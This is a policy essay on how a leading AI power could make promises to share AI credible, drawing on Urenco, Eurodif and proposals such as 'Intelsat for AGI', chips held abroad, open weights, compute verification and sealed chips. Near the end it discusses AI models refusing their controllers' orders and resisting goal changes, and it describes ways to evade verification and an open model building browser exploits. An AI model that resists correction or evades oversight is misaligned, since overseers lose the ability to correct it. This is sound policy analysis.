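Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands succeeded in sharing a sensitive nuclear technology. In 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo, agreeing to set up a joint company, Urenco, which enriches uranium for power stations. It uses gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate lighter atoms from heavier ones.

The treaty, published in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gave each country the right to an equal stake. A committee with one representative from each government made its decisions unanimously, and it had to approve the location of major plants and any transfer of the technology to outsiders. The members gave up separate commercial centrifuge businesses. No member could leave during the first ten years, and leaving after that required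 a year's notice, whereas members could leave the interim Intelsat agreement after three months.

Urenco's first plants were at Capenhurst in England and Almelo in the Netherlands, and a German one followed in the 1980s. If the Dutch government had seized the Almelo plant, it would have lost its share of Capenhurst, and Britain would still have had that plant and people who knew how to run it.

Urenco has lasted for more than half a century, but none of its three founders was far ahead of the others. All were already developing centrifuges, and they worked together mainly to share the cost. An expert group convened by the IAEA found in 2005 that even these near-equals had struggled to combine their work. In 1974 the partners agreed that each could keep its own centrifuge design. They also stopped investing equally in every plant, and the host country instead paid two-thirds, and later 90%.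 Eventually they put all the plants back under a single owner.

Urenco has been less open with newcomers. The expert group noted that its model had come to include plants in other countries, where the host had no access to the sensitive technology. The host country could seize the plant and run the centrifuges for a while, but it could not make new ones. An AI leader could similarly place chips abroad without teaching the host how to train a model.

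### Eurodif: shares without control

Eurodif, another uranium enrichment company, had five partner countries, including Iran, and a single plant, in France. In 1974 the Shah's government lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion to build the plant, in return for the right to buy 10% of the enriched uranium. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future deliveries, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

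After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new rulers cancelled the deal and stopped paying, because at first they had little interest in nuclear power. Iran demanded its loan back, while France said Iran owed compensation for its cancelled orders. *Société Eurodif and Others* (2021) covers a French court case in which companies tried to seize the loan repayments due to Iran. The governments settled at the end of 1991. Iran got back $1.6 billion, including interest, and kept an indirect stake in Eurodif.

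By then Iran wanted nuclear fuel again and asked for its uranium. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990, and Eurodif never delivered any.

In April 2007, Iran still held an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, according to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007). Iran's atomic energy organisation owned 40% of a company that owned 25% of Eurodif. The ministry said the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Iran was entitled to dividends, but France was blocking them because the UN Security Council had ordered countries to freeze the atomic energy organisation's funds.

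France could defend its actions at each stage. Iran had walked away first, it got its loan back with interest, and in 1991 it accepted terms that gave it no uranium. The freeze on dividends implemented a binding UN resolution over Iran's nuclear programme. It is therefore unclear whether France broke a promise, but Eurodif still shows that shares give an owner little protection in a dispute with the host country, whoever is to blame. French law alone governed the plant, and Iran had no alternative at home. Iran has since cited the episode as a reason to enrich uranium itself, on its own territory.

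A share could burden even a friendly partner. Italy took a 23% share of Eurodif's output, but it built fewer nuclear power stations than planned and had to pay for fuel it could not use. A country that committed to buying a fixed share of an AI project's computing power would run the same risk.

| | Claim on income | Vote | Physical control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's smaller members | Yes, but worth little | Yes, more so after 1973 | Their own ground stations, not the satellites |
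| Urenco's founders | Yes, in equal shares | A veto each | Plants in all three countries, and the knowledge to run them |
| Iran in Eurodif | Yes, until France blocked it | A small indirect voice | None |

### Proposals for AI

The members of CERN, the European physics laboratory, share the cost of basic research and publish the results, so a host would gain little by seizing it. This limits its value as a model for an international AI project, though people often suggest it as one.

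The most detailed plan for joint ownership is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which presents it as work in progress. Nine countries would found an "Intelsat for AGI": the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop training frontier models separately and hire one or more existing companies to build AGI for them. The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Other countries and companies could buy 23%, and the remaining 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models of their own.

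Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could unlock them unless six of the nine agreed. Forethought includes both measures to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has built AGI.

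The voting rules might restrain the United States less than they appear to. It could win ordinary votes alone, but major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. Companies that bought shares would get no votes, so if they bought the entire 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%, enough to reach two-thirds alone. The main proposal guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision, but the draft treaty attached to it omits this requirement.

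Kenya could receive shares without paying for them. Half of the 10% would be split equally among countries and half according to population, which would give Kenya about 0.06% if every country took part. If the project made $11 trillion in a year, as in the earlier example of the windfall clause, Kenya would get roughly $6.7 billion, or about $115 per person. However, like Iran in Eurodif, Kenya would own shares in a project that other countries controlled. The project's voting members would decide whether Kenya remained in good standing, and if they decided it had not, Kenya would lose its income and its access to AI-related trade.

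The timing is also less favourable than it was for Intelsat. Under the draft treaty, permanent terms would replace the interim ones within five years of the arrival of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members renegotiated after the American lead had narrowed, whereas these partners might have to renegotiate just after the United States had become far stronger. They would do better to settle the permanent terms before training began.

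A looser proposal, from 2023, is a Frontier AI Collaborative. This partnership between governments and companies would develop advanced AI or buy it from existing developers, then distribute it to countries that the market serves badly. Membership could be a reward for accepting safety rules. If the Collaborative bought access, the developer would keep the weights and could stop selling. A Collaborative that built its own models would have to share them widely enough to be useful while keeping dangerous ones from spreading.

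*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes the arrangement that would require the least change. Companies would keep building AI, while governments would encourage people around the world to buy shares in these companies and would reduce the risk of confiscation. This could start immediately, since some leading developers are already publicly traded. But the shares would mainly give investors a claim on income, and people without savings could not buy them. The host government could also collect most of the gains through taxes. The proposal allows higher taxes on enormous profits and treats rates close to 100% as confiscation, but it includes nothing that would stop a dominant government from setting such rates.

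| Proposal | Who owns the weights | Who holds the chips | What stops the host from seizing the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The joint organisation, with each founder holding an encrypted part | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Shutdown switches, divided weights and data centres abroad |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | The Collaborative or its suppliers | Undecided | Nothing specific |
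| Open Global Investment | The companies | The companies or their cloud providers | Laws and investors' expectations |

### Would a leader join, and would it stay?

Joint projects can be slow. Intelsat launched its first satellite less than a year after the interim agreement, but Comsat had ordered the satellite before anyone signed. The permanent terms took four years to negotiate and bring into force, and Intelsat's managers later wanted privatisation partly to make decisions faster. If the United States is about seven months ahead of China in AI, a 60-day wait like Intelsat's would use up more than a quarter of its lead. Members of a joint AI project could reduce the delay by leaving daily management to a company, as Intelsat did, and voting only on a few major questions.

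Leaks are a more serious problem. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argued that a multilateral project might be unable to stop its technology from spreading. Urenco's history supports the concern. Bannink, a researcher at a Dutch nuclear archive, has written about the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor in the 1970s. Khan took designs home for Pakistan's bomb programme, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan still had to find parts and build the machines, but someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough chips to run them. A purely Dutch project might have leaked in the same way, but each country that joins an AI project adds people and sites that a spy could target.

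The hardest objection is that a leader might have no reason to join. Forethought suggests that allies could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips, and could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. These offers and threats are most likely to work while the United States is unsure of winning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning the AI race alone is worth 100 to the United States, winning with partners is worth 52, and losing is worth −100. If a joint project has a 95% chance of winning, joining it is worth about 44. The United States should then join if its chance of winning alone is below about 72%. Going alone is worth 40 if that chance is 70%, and 60 if it is 80%.

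The same calculation could tempt the United States to leave later. If the joint project succeeded, the United States could seize the data centres on its own territory and try to keep everything. Its partners would still have the other half of the chips and, if the encryption worked as planned, any six of them could unlock the weights without American help. Seizure would therefore create a rival with similar technology, which is a much stronger deterrent than anything Iran had against France. The deterrent might still fail if the United States could copy the weights while the model was running and use a few weeks' head start to disable the other data centres.

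Countries outside the project could have less leverage than they do now. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that outsiders might force a single leading country to share its weights by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. They would find this harder against a group of countries that contained the whole chip supply chain. The Netherlands would gain a vote and some data centres by joining, but a country left outside, such as Kenya, could no longer hope that the Dutch and the Americans would compete for its support.

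## Chips and model weights held abroad

Unlike Iran, which held shares in a French plant, a recipient that hosts part of the leader's AI system might be able to keep the AI running after a quarrel, or at least punish the leader by taking equipment the leader needs.

Hosting the equipment doesn't guarantee either of these. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and points out that a government doesn't control an activity just because the activity happens on its territory. Vietnam, for example, hosts four positions in this framework, including plants that assemble and test chips, but Vietnamese companies hold only one.

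### Who can switch off a data centre in Abu Dhabi?

Many parties share control of Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI lists Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as the other partners. The table shows what each party could do in practice, regardless of what the contracts allow. Firmware is the software built into chips and servers.

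| Layer | Who controls it | How they could stop the data centre | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | The UAE and G42 | Lock the doors | At once |
| Power | The UAE | Cut the supply | At once |
| Chips | American companies run them, but the UAE can reach them | Seize or destroy them | Hours |
| Firmware and spare parts | Nvidia and other equipment makers | Refuse repairs and fixes | Months or years |
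| Model weights | OpenAI | Delete them or withhold the keys that decrypt them | Minutes |
| Operators | American companies working with G42 | Withdraw staff and remote access | Days |
| Updates | OpenAI | Stop supplying new versions | Slowly, as the model becomes outdated |
| Export law | The US government | Order American companies to stop | Hours or days, as in June 2026 |

Nearly all of these parties could stop the data centre, but none could easily keep it running alone. If the UAE seized the chips, it would need another model and engineers to run it. Without spare parts, the chips would also wear out. If one in ten failed each year, about two-thirds would still work after four years, but they would be badly outdated by then.

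Electricity is probably the UAE's strongest layer. At full capacity, the 5-gigawatt campus that includes Stargate could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current electricity demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Few countries could offer that much. But if the tenants left, the UAE could be stuck with power stations it had built for them.

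The two governments have also agreed on who may use the campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce says the campus's computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. An Emirati hospital might therefore be able to use chips a few miles away only as the customer of an American company.

The UAE's government and approved Emirati companies can also buy their own chips without applying for a licence each time. NYU DRI's *The AI Race Beyond Chips* explains that the Commerce Department linked this permission to Emirati investment in American AI infrastructure. Owning the chips lets the UAE choose what to run on them. But Almansour's *The Global Compute Cartel* points out that American law still applies to American-origin technology after a foreign company buys it. US officials have no police powers in Abu Dhabi, but they can punish an American company that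 repairs the chips.

The US government can also change the rules after a country has built its data centres. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and required licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* found it unclear what rights the US government would keep over the use of chips there, or how it could punish violations. Some commentators have proposed "data embassies", which would put data stored in the Gulf under US jurisdiction, but in a serious dispute Emirati police would still control physical access to data centres in the UAE.

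Exporters have a reason to make seized chips less useful. According to Leicht's *The Future of AI Export Deals*, importers want a supply of AI that no foreign government can use against them, while exporters want it to be expensive for customers to switch suppliers. A developer that designs its own chips can sell them as a package with its models. A country that seized those chips might struggle to run other developers' models on them, whereas Nvidia's chips can run almost any model.

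The UAE would also have a lot to lose by seizing equipment. G42's chief executive hopes to export AI services, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services as Abu Dhabi* (2026). Foreign customers would be wary of a host that had confiscated a tenant's chips.

### Chips as a hostage

Patell and Guest propose an arrangement modeled on escrow, in which a third party holds valuable assets and returns them only if their owner keeps a promise. The United States would place a significant number of AI chips in a jurisdiction over which it had little control, and keep using them remotely to train and run models. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

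Holding chips and model weights abroad could make a promise to share more credible, as well as a promise not to attack. However, Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept it today.

Stargate UAE would make a poor escrow. Stan reports that the video in which Iran's armed forces named it as a target included a map placing it next to Al Dhafra Air Base, where the United States keeps aircraft. A country that relies on American forces for protection is unlikely to seize American chips, and those forces would be nearby if the United States decided to take them back. A more independent host would be more useful to recipients, but the United States would worry that it might invent a pretext for keeping the chips or let China use them.

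Patell and Guest identify three difficulties. The first is deciding when to return the assets. If the United States got them back on a fixed date, it could keep its promise until then and break it the next day. Chips partly solve this because their owner can leave them abroad indefinitely and still use them. Another option is to return the assets a set number of years after the United States reaches some level of AI capability. That would give other countries a limited period of safety in which to negotiate or catch up, but it would not secure payments meant to last for generations.

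It is also hard to decide how much a leader should keep abroad. Suppose it has promised to pay $10 billion a year indefinitely. At an interest rate of 5%, it would need $200 billion today to fund those payments, so it would save that much by breaking the promise. It would have to risk losing at least as much in chips, nearly seven times the reported $30 billion cost of the Abu Dhabi project. And because chips lose value as better ones come out, it would have to keep adding more.

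AI could make even $200 billion trivial to the leader. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the escrow as the leader's economy grows, or using assets that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Americans might badly want the original Declaration of Independence back, but for the same reason Congress would be reluctant to send it abroad.

A leader strong enough to break its promise might still be strong enough to take the chips back by force. As a partial answer, Patell and Guest propose that the host destroy the chips as soon as it sees the United States attacking another country. The United States would then have to strike both countries at once.

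This works less well for a promise to share. A host might hesitate to destroy $200 billion of American equipment over a late payment, especially if it feared retaliation, and it would have no threat left if it did. It could more believably threaten to switch off a tenth of the chips for each missed payment.

A third country could destroy the chips too. Services from the two Amazon data centres that Iran damaged in March were still disrupted in September, according to Stan. Spreading the chips across several countries would reduce this risk and make it harder for the leader to recover them all by force.

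### How growth shrinks a fixed stake

Chips can lose their value as leverage even if nobody seizes or destroys them. Suppose recipients host 20% of the world's capacity to run AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Li estimated the growth of this capacity for the research group Epoch AI in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026). If the total starts at 100 and grows at that rate, it reaches 460 a year later. Recipients who add no capacity would still have 20, which is about 4% of the new total.

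| What recipients add during the year | Their capacity | Their share of 460 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 4.3% |
| 10% of the new capacity | 56 | 12.2% |
| 20% of the new capacity | 92 | 20% |

If they add nothing for a second year at the same pace, their share falls below 1%.

The result depends on how one measures capacity. Li estimates that raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, which would leave recipients with 7.7%. But raw capacity understates how quickly a recipient's older chips fall behind, because newer chips run agents much better than their raw speed suggests.

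A starting share of 20% is close to what countries other than the United States and China have received. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The remaining 18% has gone to all other countries, and some of that belongs to American companies. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

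Dilution matters little to a hospital that needs a fixed amount of computing power, because its chips can do as much work as before. It matters a great deal to a country that wants to deter the leader by threatening to seize its chips. Suppose the leader controls all the world's capacity but keeps some of it abroad. If capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, the leader could replace a loss of 4.3% in about 11 days and a loss of 20% in about 53 days. Seizure would set the leader back for much longer if the countries holding the chips could also stop it from getting new ones, for example by withholding lithography machines.

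A better agreement would give recipients a fixed share of capacity, with new chips arriving every month. If the leader stopped sending them, a 20% share would fall to about 14% after three months and 9% after six. Recipients would have some warning, but they would have to use their leverage quickly.

Model weights might be a more powerful hostage than chips. A third party could hold a copy of the leader's best model and give it to the recipients if the leader broke its promise. Software customers sometimes use a similar arrangement for source code, in case their supplier goes out of business. Losing exclusive control of its best model could hurt the leader much more than losing 11 days' growth in computing power. But the leader would have to keep depositing new versions, and it would worry about theft.

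### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights can later stop offering the download, but it can't delete copies that other people have already made. Open weights are therefore one of the few forms of sharing that a leader cannot take back.

Having a copy of the model's weights on his phone can protect a Kenyan farmer directly, without any help from his government. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. If the model's developer went bankrupt or the United States banned AI exports to Kenya, the phone would still recognise the same diseases. It might not recognise a new one, because the farmer has no right to the next version of the model.

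Larger models need a lot of computing power. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released in December 2026, has about 1.1 trillion weights. If each weight takes up one byte, a single copy needs 1.1 terabytes of memory, or at least six chips with 192 gigabytes each. A Kenyan university could probably afford six chips, but a service for the whole country would need far more.

A recipient can rent the chips instead. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March. Because different companies can host the same open model, a country that loses one host can move to another. But if most of those companies or their chips are American, one US government order could still affect many of them.

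Having the weights also does not let a country rebuild the model from scratch. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full training-data information that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Engineers can run such a model and adapt it to a language such as Swahili, but they would have to work out for themselves how to train a successor.

### How far behind are open models?

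Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models in days, by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

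The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By this measure, the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

Other estimates cover particular abilities. Mozilla used data on how long a task AI can complete, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking and related skills.

| What the estimate covers | How far open models trail |
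|---|---|
| Best open model overall, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Best American open model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 (Mozilla) | About 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |

Cloutier and colleagues warn against measuring the gap with one fixed set of tests, since each test reflects what mattered when it was written. They add that the best open models can now do many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic most of its money. That helps recipients who want useful services. But for a country worried about a decisive strategic advantage, the gap may be larger than these figures suggest, because leading companies may have better models that they haven't released. And if progress speeds up, a three-month-old model could be much further behind the newest ones than it is today.

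Recipients also depend on companies continuing to publish model weights. The best open models come mainly from Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Other sources include Amazon and a Swiss public consortium that released its training data and code as well as its weights. Mozilla reports that officials in Washington debated a ban on open models in 2026 and decided against it.

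A company that is behind has a commercial reason to publish its model weights, since a free model can attract users and weaken the leader's hold on the market. If it took the lead, it could earn more by selling access. The current supply of open models therefore depends partly on competition, and it might end if one company or country pulled far ahead. Recipients would keep the older models, but these might be of little use against the leader's newer ones.

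### The safety objection

The strongest argument against publishing weights is that criminals can download them too. Epoch AI tested what they could do with GLM 5.3, an open model from Z.ai, during the "patch gap", the time between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. Without human help, GLM 5.3 worked out which flaws Firefox's fixes repaired and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files from anyone who opened one of the model's web pages in an affected browser.

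The researchers ran the test offline and could not repeat the result with the Chrome browser, but they expect such attacks to increase as open models improve. A company that sells access to a closed model can block a criminal's account, and can withdraw the model if it discovers a serious danger, but a company that has made the weights public can do neither. Patell and Guest note that anyone with the weights can also cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

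Supporters of open weights can reply that if open models trail closed ones by six or seven months in cybersecurity, software companies can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws first. This head start helps less with the patch gap, because the fix itself reveals the flaw to attackers, and it helps recipients less if they can't use the best closed models themselves. A few months might also be far too short to protect people against a new pathogen that an open model had helped someone create.

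A leader could compromise by promising to publish each model's weights a year after its release, once it had studied the dangers. Recipients would still have to trust the leader to publish the next model's weights. A model powerful enough to give the leader a decisive strategic advantage would probably also be among the most dangerous to publish, so the leader would have both a legitimate safety reason and a selfish reason to withhold it.

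## Promises that can be checked or that enforce themselves

A leader that promised to publish its best model every year could break that promise secretly, by publishing a weaker model, or openly, by publishing nothing. Verification, which means checking whether the leader is keeping its promise, would expose the secret breach. To prevent an open breach, recipients would need enforcement, which penalizes the leader for breaking its promise or makes breaking it impossible.

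The body that checks whether a promise is kept is often not the one that enforces it. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, but if a country seems to be cheating, the agency mainly reports it to the UN Security Council and leaves any punishment to governments. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that states will need both checking and enforcement if AI agreements are to hold.

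Verification helps most while recipients can still punish the leader. In the earlier example, the leader saves 10 a year by defaulting and recipients can impose a penalty of 30. If they have only a 30% chance of detecting a secret default, the expected penalty is 9 and the leader defaults. If inspections raise that chance to 90%, the expected penalty is 27 and the leader pays. Once the leader is so dominant that recipients can impose a penalty of only 3, it gains by defaulting even if inspectors are certain to detect it.

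### What a recipient would have to check

| Promise | What the recipient has to establish | How hard it is |
|---|---|---|
| A share of revenue | The company's accounts are complete | Familiar work for auditors, if they can see the whole corporate group |
| A number of chips | The chips arrive and nobody has tampered with them | Largely possible today |
| A share of computing time | How much the leader has, and how much of it serves recipients | Needs new equipment in data centres |
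| Access to a named model | The answers really come from that model | Needs evidence from the chips that run it |
| Access to the best model | The same, and that the leader has nothing better | Hardest |

Suppose a Kenyan clinic has a right to use a particular model. At busy times the company could save money by sending the clinic's questions to a smaller model, and the doctors might never notice. They could try test questions, but a dishonest company might recognise these and send them to the full model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a better check, in which the chips sign a certificate showing which model produced each answer.

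A certificate cannot show that the company has no better model. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has an AI capability by using it, but proving that it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence. Inspectors would have to account for all the large jobs in the data centres they know about and make sure there are no other data centres.

Inspectors could estimate how much hidden training a leader could do by counting its chips. Suppose a leader has a million AI chips and inspectors can account for the work of 950,000. If training a frontier model takes 100,000 chips three months, the other 50,000 could do it in about six. The methods that Baker and colleagues study would catch only projects that use thousands of chips for months. A company could share its best model as promised, then use much less computing than that to improve its own copy undetected.

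Recipients might do better to ask for equal treatment. Inspectors could check that Kenyan hospitals get the same model as American hospitals by comparing two known services, without searching for a secret one.

### How inspectors would work, and how soon

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence:

- security features inside AI chips;
- devices that record samples of the data passing between chips;
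- sensors, such as power meters;
- whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence agencies.

In one version, the leader declares what its chips have been doing. Inspectors rerun random pieces of that work on a secure computer and compare the results. They also check the power meters to see whether the chips used more electricity than the declared work required.

The leader would not want inspectors to see its model weights. Confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips, could let both sides approve a test, run it on the secret data and see only the result. Harack (2026) reports in *AI Verification* that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated this. He thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. His caution seems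 justified. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a highly certified Intel security module in 2020, and an AI leader would have far better tools.

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what happens inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. In April 2026 Harack still expected a robust verification system to take a few years.

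Whistleblower programmes need little new technology, so governments could start them much sooner. But their value depends on how many people know about a violation, and a company that had replaced most of its staff with AI would have few potential whistleblowers. Kenya's intelligence service is unlikely to have sources inside an American AI company, so Kenya would have to trust what other governments told it.

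Much of this research is about proving restraint. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) excludes benefit sharing from its scope. Harack and colleagues cover it, but they treat whether a leader will keep providing access as a matter of political commitment, which verification cannot settle.

### Chips that enforce the rules

A more ambitious idea is to build enforcement into the chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a device that would work as follows:

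1. The manufacturer seals an AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, called the guarantee processor.
2. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor. It could add up the computing used to train a model, for example, and sign a statement that the total was below a limit, without revealing the exact figure.
3. If the parties want enforcement as well as verification, the guarantee processor refuses to run work that breaks their rules.
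4. To change the rules, someone must install new software carrying the right digital signatures. The parties decide in advance who signs, which could be the chip's owner alone or a group of states.
5. The guarantee processor needs a software update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, or it blocks the AI chip.
6. If the device detects someone tampering with the case, it erases its secret keys. It could also blow microscopic fuses to destroy the AI chip.

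Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the devices is feasible, but in April 2025 they thought that strong physical security and good verification methods could take several years. Patell and Guest repeated that estimate in February 2026. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the devices as "conceptual".

These devices could secure some promises to share AI. A leader could put its model on sealed chips controlled by another state, which would get what Petrie and colleagues call "irrevocable private black box access". Kenya, for example, could keep the chips in Nairobi and use the model without the leader being able to see its questions or switch the model off. Kenya could not copy the weights or remove the model's safeguards, so the leader would have less reason to refuse this access.

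If every update needed the leader's signature, the leader could end Kenya's access within three months by not signing. Kenya would want its model to be one of the "irrevocably allowed workloads" that Petrie and colleagues discuss, but even then Kenya would have no right to the next model.

Recipients would also have to trust a device that the leader may have designed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest putting two guarantee processors in each device, one from each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Countries outside both blocs could then trust the device as long as the blocs did not collude. A country such as Kenya might not be reassured, since rival superpowers have cooperated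 before to keep nuclear technology from others.

Inspectors could also take devices apart to look for fakes. If they tested one in every thousand devices, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one fake if there were 1,000 fakes, and a 99% chance if there were 5,000. This works well against secret training, which needs many chips, but badly against theft, because a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a model, and that device would have a 0.1% chance of being tested. A leader might therefore still hesitate to send its best model abroad.

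The most serious limit is that a state able to make chips can leave the system by building new chips without the device. If a leader left the device off all its new chips and its capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, as in the earlier example of chips held abroad, about 78% of its capacity would be outside the rules by the end of that year.

Petrie and colleagues built a simple model of when major powers would stay in a comprehensive agreement. It suggests that they would stay if three conditions held:

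- a state that left would have at most a 75% chance of winning the race;
- racing would carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophe;
- winning would be no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the balance of power.

By a rough calculation that counts defeat and catastrophe as worth nothing, leaving is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as the 1 from staying. A leader with a 95% chance of winning instead of 75% would get about 1.28 by leaving. Sealed chips would therefore bind close competitors better than they would bind a state that was sure of its lead.

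### AI systems that keep their makers' promises

A leader could also try to build a promise into the AI itself. Developers train models to follow model specifications, documents that set out how they want a model to behave. Patell and Guest suggest that these specifications include respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter. They compare this to treaty-following AI.

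The same approach could support a promise to share. An AI that managed a company's accounts might refuse to hide profits that the company owed under a windfall clause. This could work even against a leader too powerful for any court to restrain, because a government or company that relied on AI for nearly everything would struggle to act if its AI refused to help.

But the leader controls the AI and can retrain it. Patell and Guest add that developers still cannot make models refuse certain requests reliably. Recipients would also have to know that the model in use was the one they had tested, and that the leader had no other model without the rule. A specification that the leader can change may still be worth something if the leader has to announce the change, since doing so would slightly hurt its reputation.

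A model that follows the rule might also help to build a successor that doesn't. Patell and Guest consider a chain in which each system helps to build a new one only if the new one has the same rule. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing the rule on correctly, the rule has about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. Engineers could also train a new model without the old one's help. And an AI that resists changes to its goals is dangerous in itself, because people may need to correct those goals.

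Patell and Guest's most extreme proposals would apply to weapons and other vital assets. An active shield is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. To work as a foreclosure guarantee, it would have to make up a large part of the leader's arsenal, and rivals would have to be sure the leader had not tampered with it. Under automatic degradation, a first strike by the leader would trigger damage to its own assets, for example by cutting power to its military data centres. Both sides would have reason to fool the sensors that detect a strike. The closest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, but Russia and China rejected the result. Even an automatic penalty may therefore need other governments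 to carry it out.

### The dangers of a promise nobody can undo

Suppose a leader gave 50 countries irrevocable access to a model, and researchers later found a way to make it help design a pathogen. As with open weights, the developer could not simply withdraw the model, and it might have to ask 50 governments to switch off their chips. A promise of money can also do harm, for example if the recipient government starts a war and spends the money on weapons.

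Allowing amendments would let the parties correct mistakes in a promise, but anyone who can amend it alone can also cancel it. The Montreal Protocol's fund, where donors and recipients can block each other, suggests a compromise. If changes to the rules on a chip needed signatures from both groups, they could correct a mistake together, but neither could rewrite the deal alone. However, they might fail to agree in an emergency.

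Tools that make promises credible can also make threats credible. Suppose a leader threatens to cut off any country that buys Chinese chips. A large customer might not believe it, because the leader would lose a lot of revenue by following through. If the leader's chips enforced the rule automatically and nobody could change it, the customer would have to take the threat seriously. Patell and Guest also worry that if the United States could bind itself, adversaries might pressure it into commitments it should not make.

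Hardware controls could also weaken the leverage that countries get from hosting a leader's chips. Petrie and colleagues recommend considering export rules that would require chips to erase their memory, or even disable themselves, as a precaution against seizure. The host could still deprive the leader of the chips, but could no longer hope to use them. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling compute could be abused, and suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule, which would protect those states better than it would protect Kenya.

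### Promises to give and promises to refrain

| Tool | Promise to refrain | Promise to give |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Can expose secret projects | Can show what recipients got, but cannot make the leader provide it |
| Sealed chips in the leader's data centres | Can block forbidden training | Could reserve computing time for recipients |
| Sealed chips in the recipient's country | Little use | Can secure access to the models already on them |
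| Rules in a model's specification | The AI refuses to help with an attack | The AI refuses to help evade payment, or makes the payment itself |
| Active shields | Can prevent a first strike | No use |
| Automatic degradation | Penalises an attack | Could penalise a missed payment, if everyone trusts the evidence |

Most of these tools work by blocking an action, so they suit promises not to do something. For example, a chip that can't be used to train a forbidden model directly enforces a promise not to train it. But if the leader misses a promised payment, shutting down its chips only punishes the leader and doesn't get the money to the recipient.

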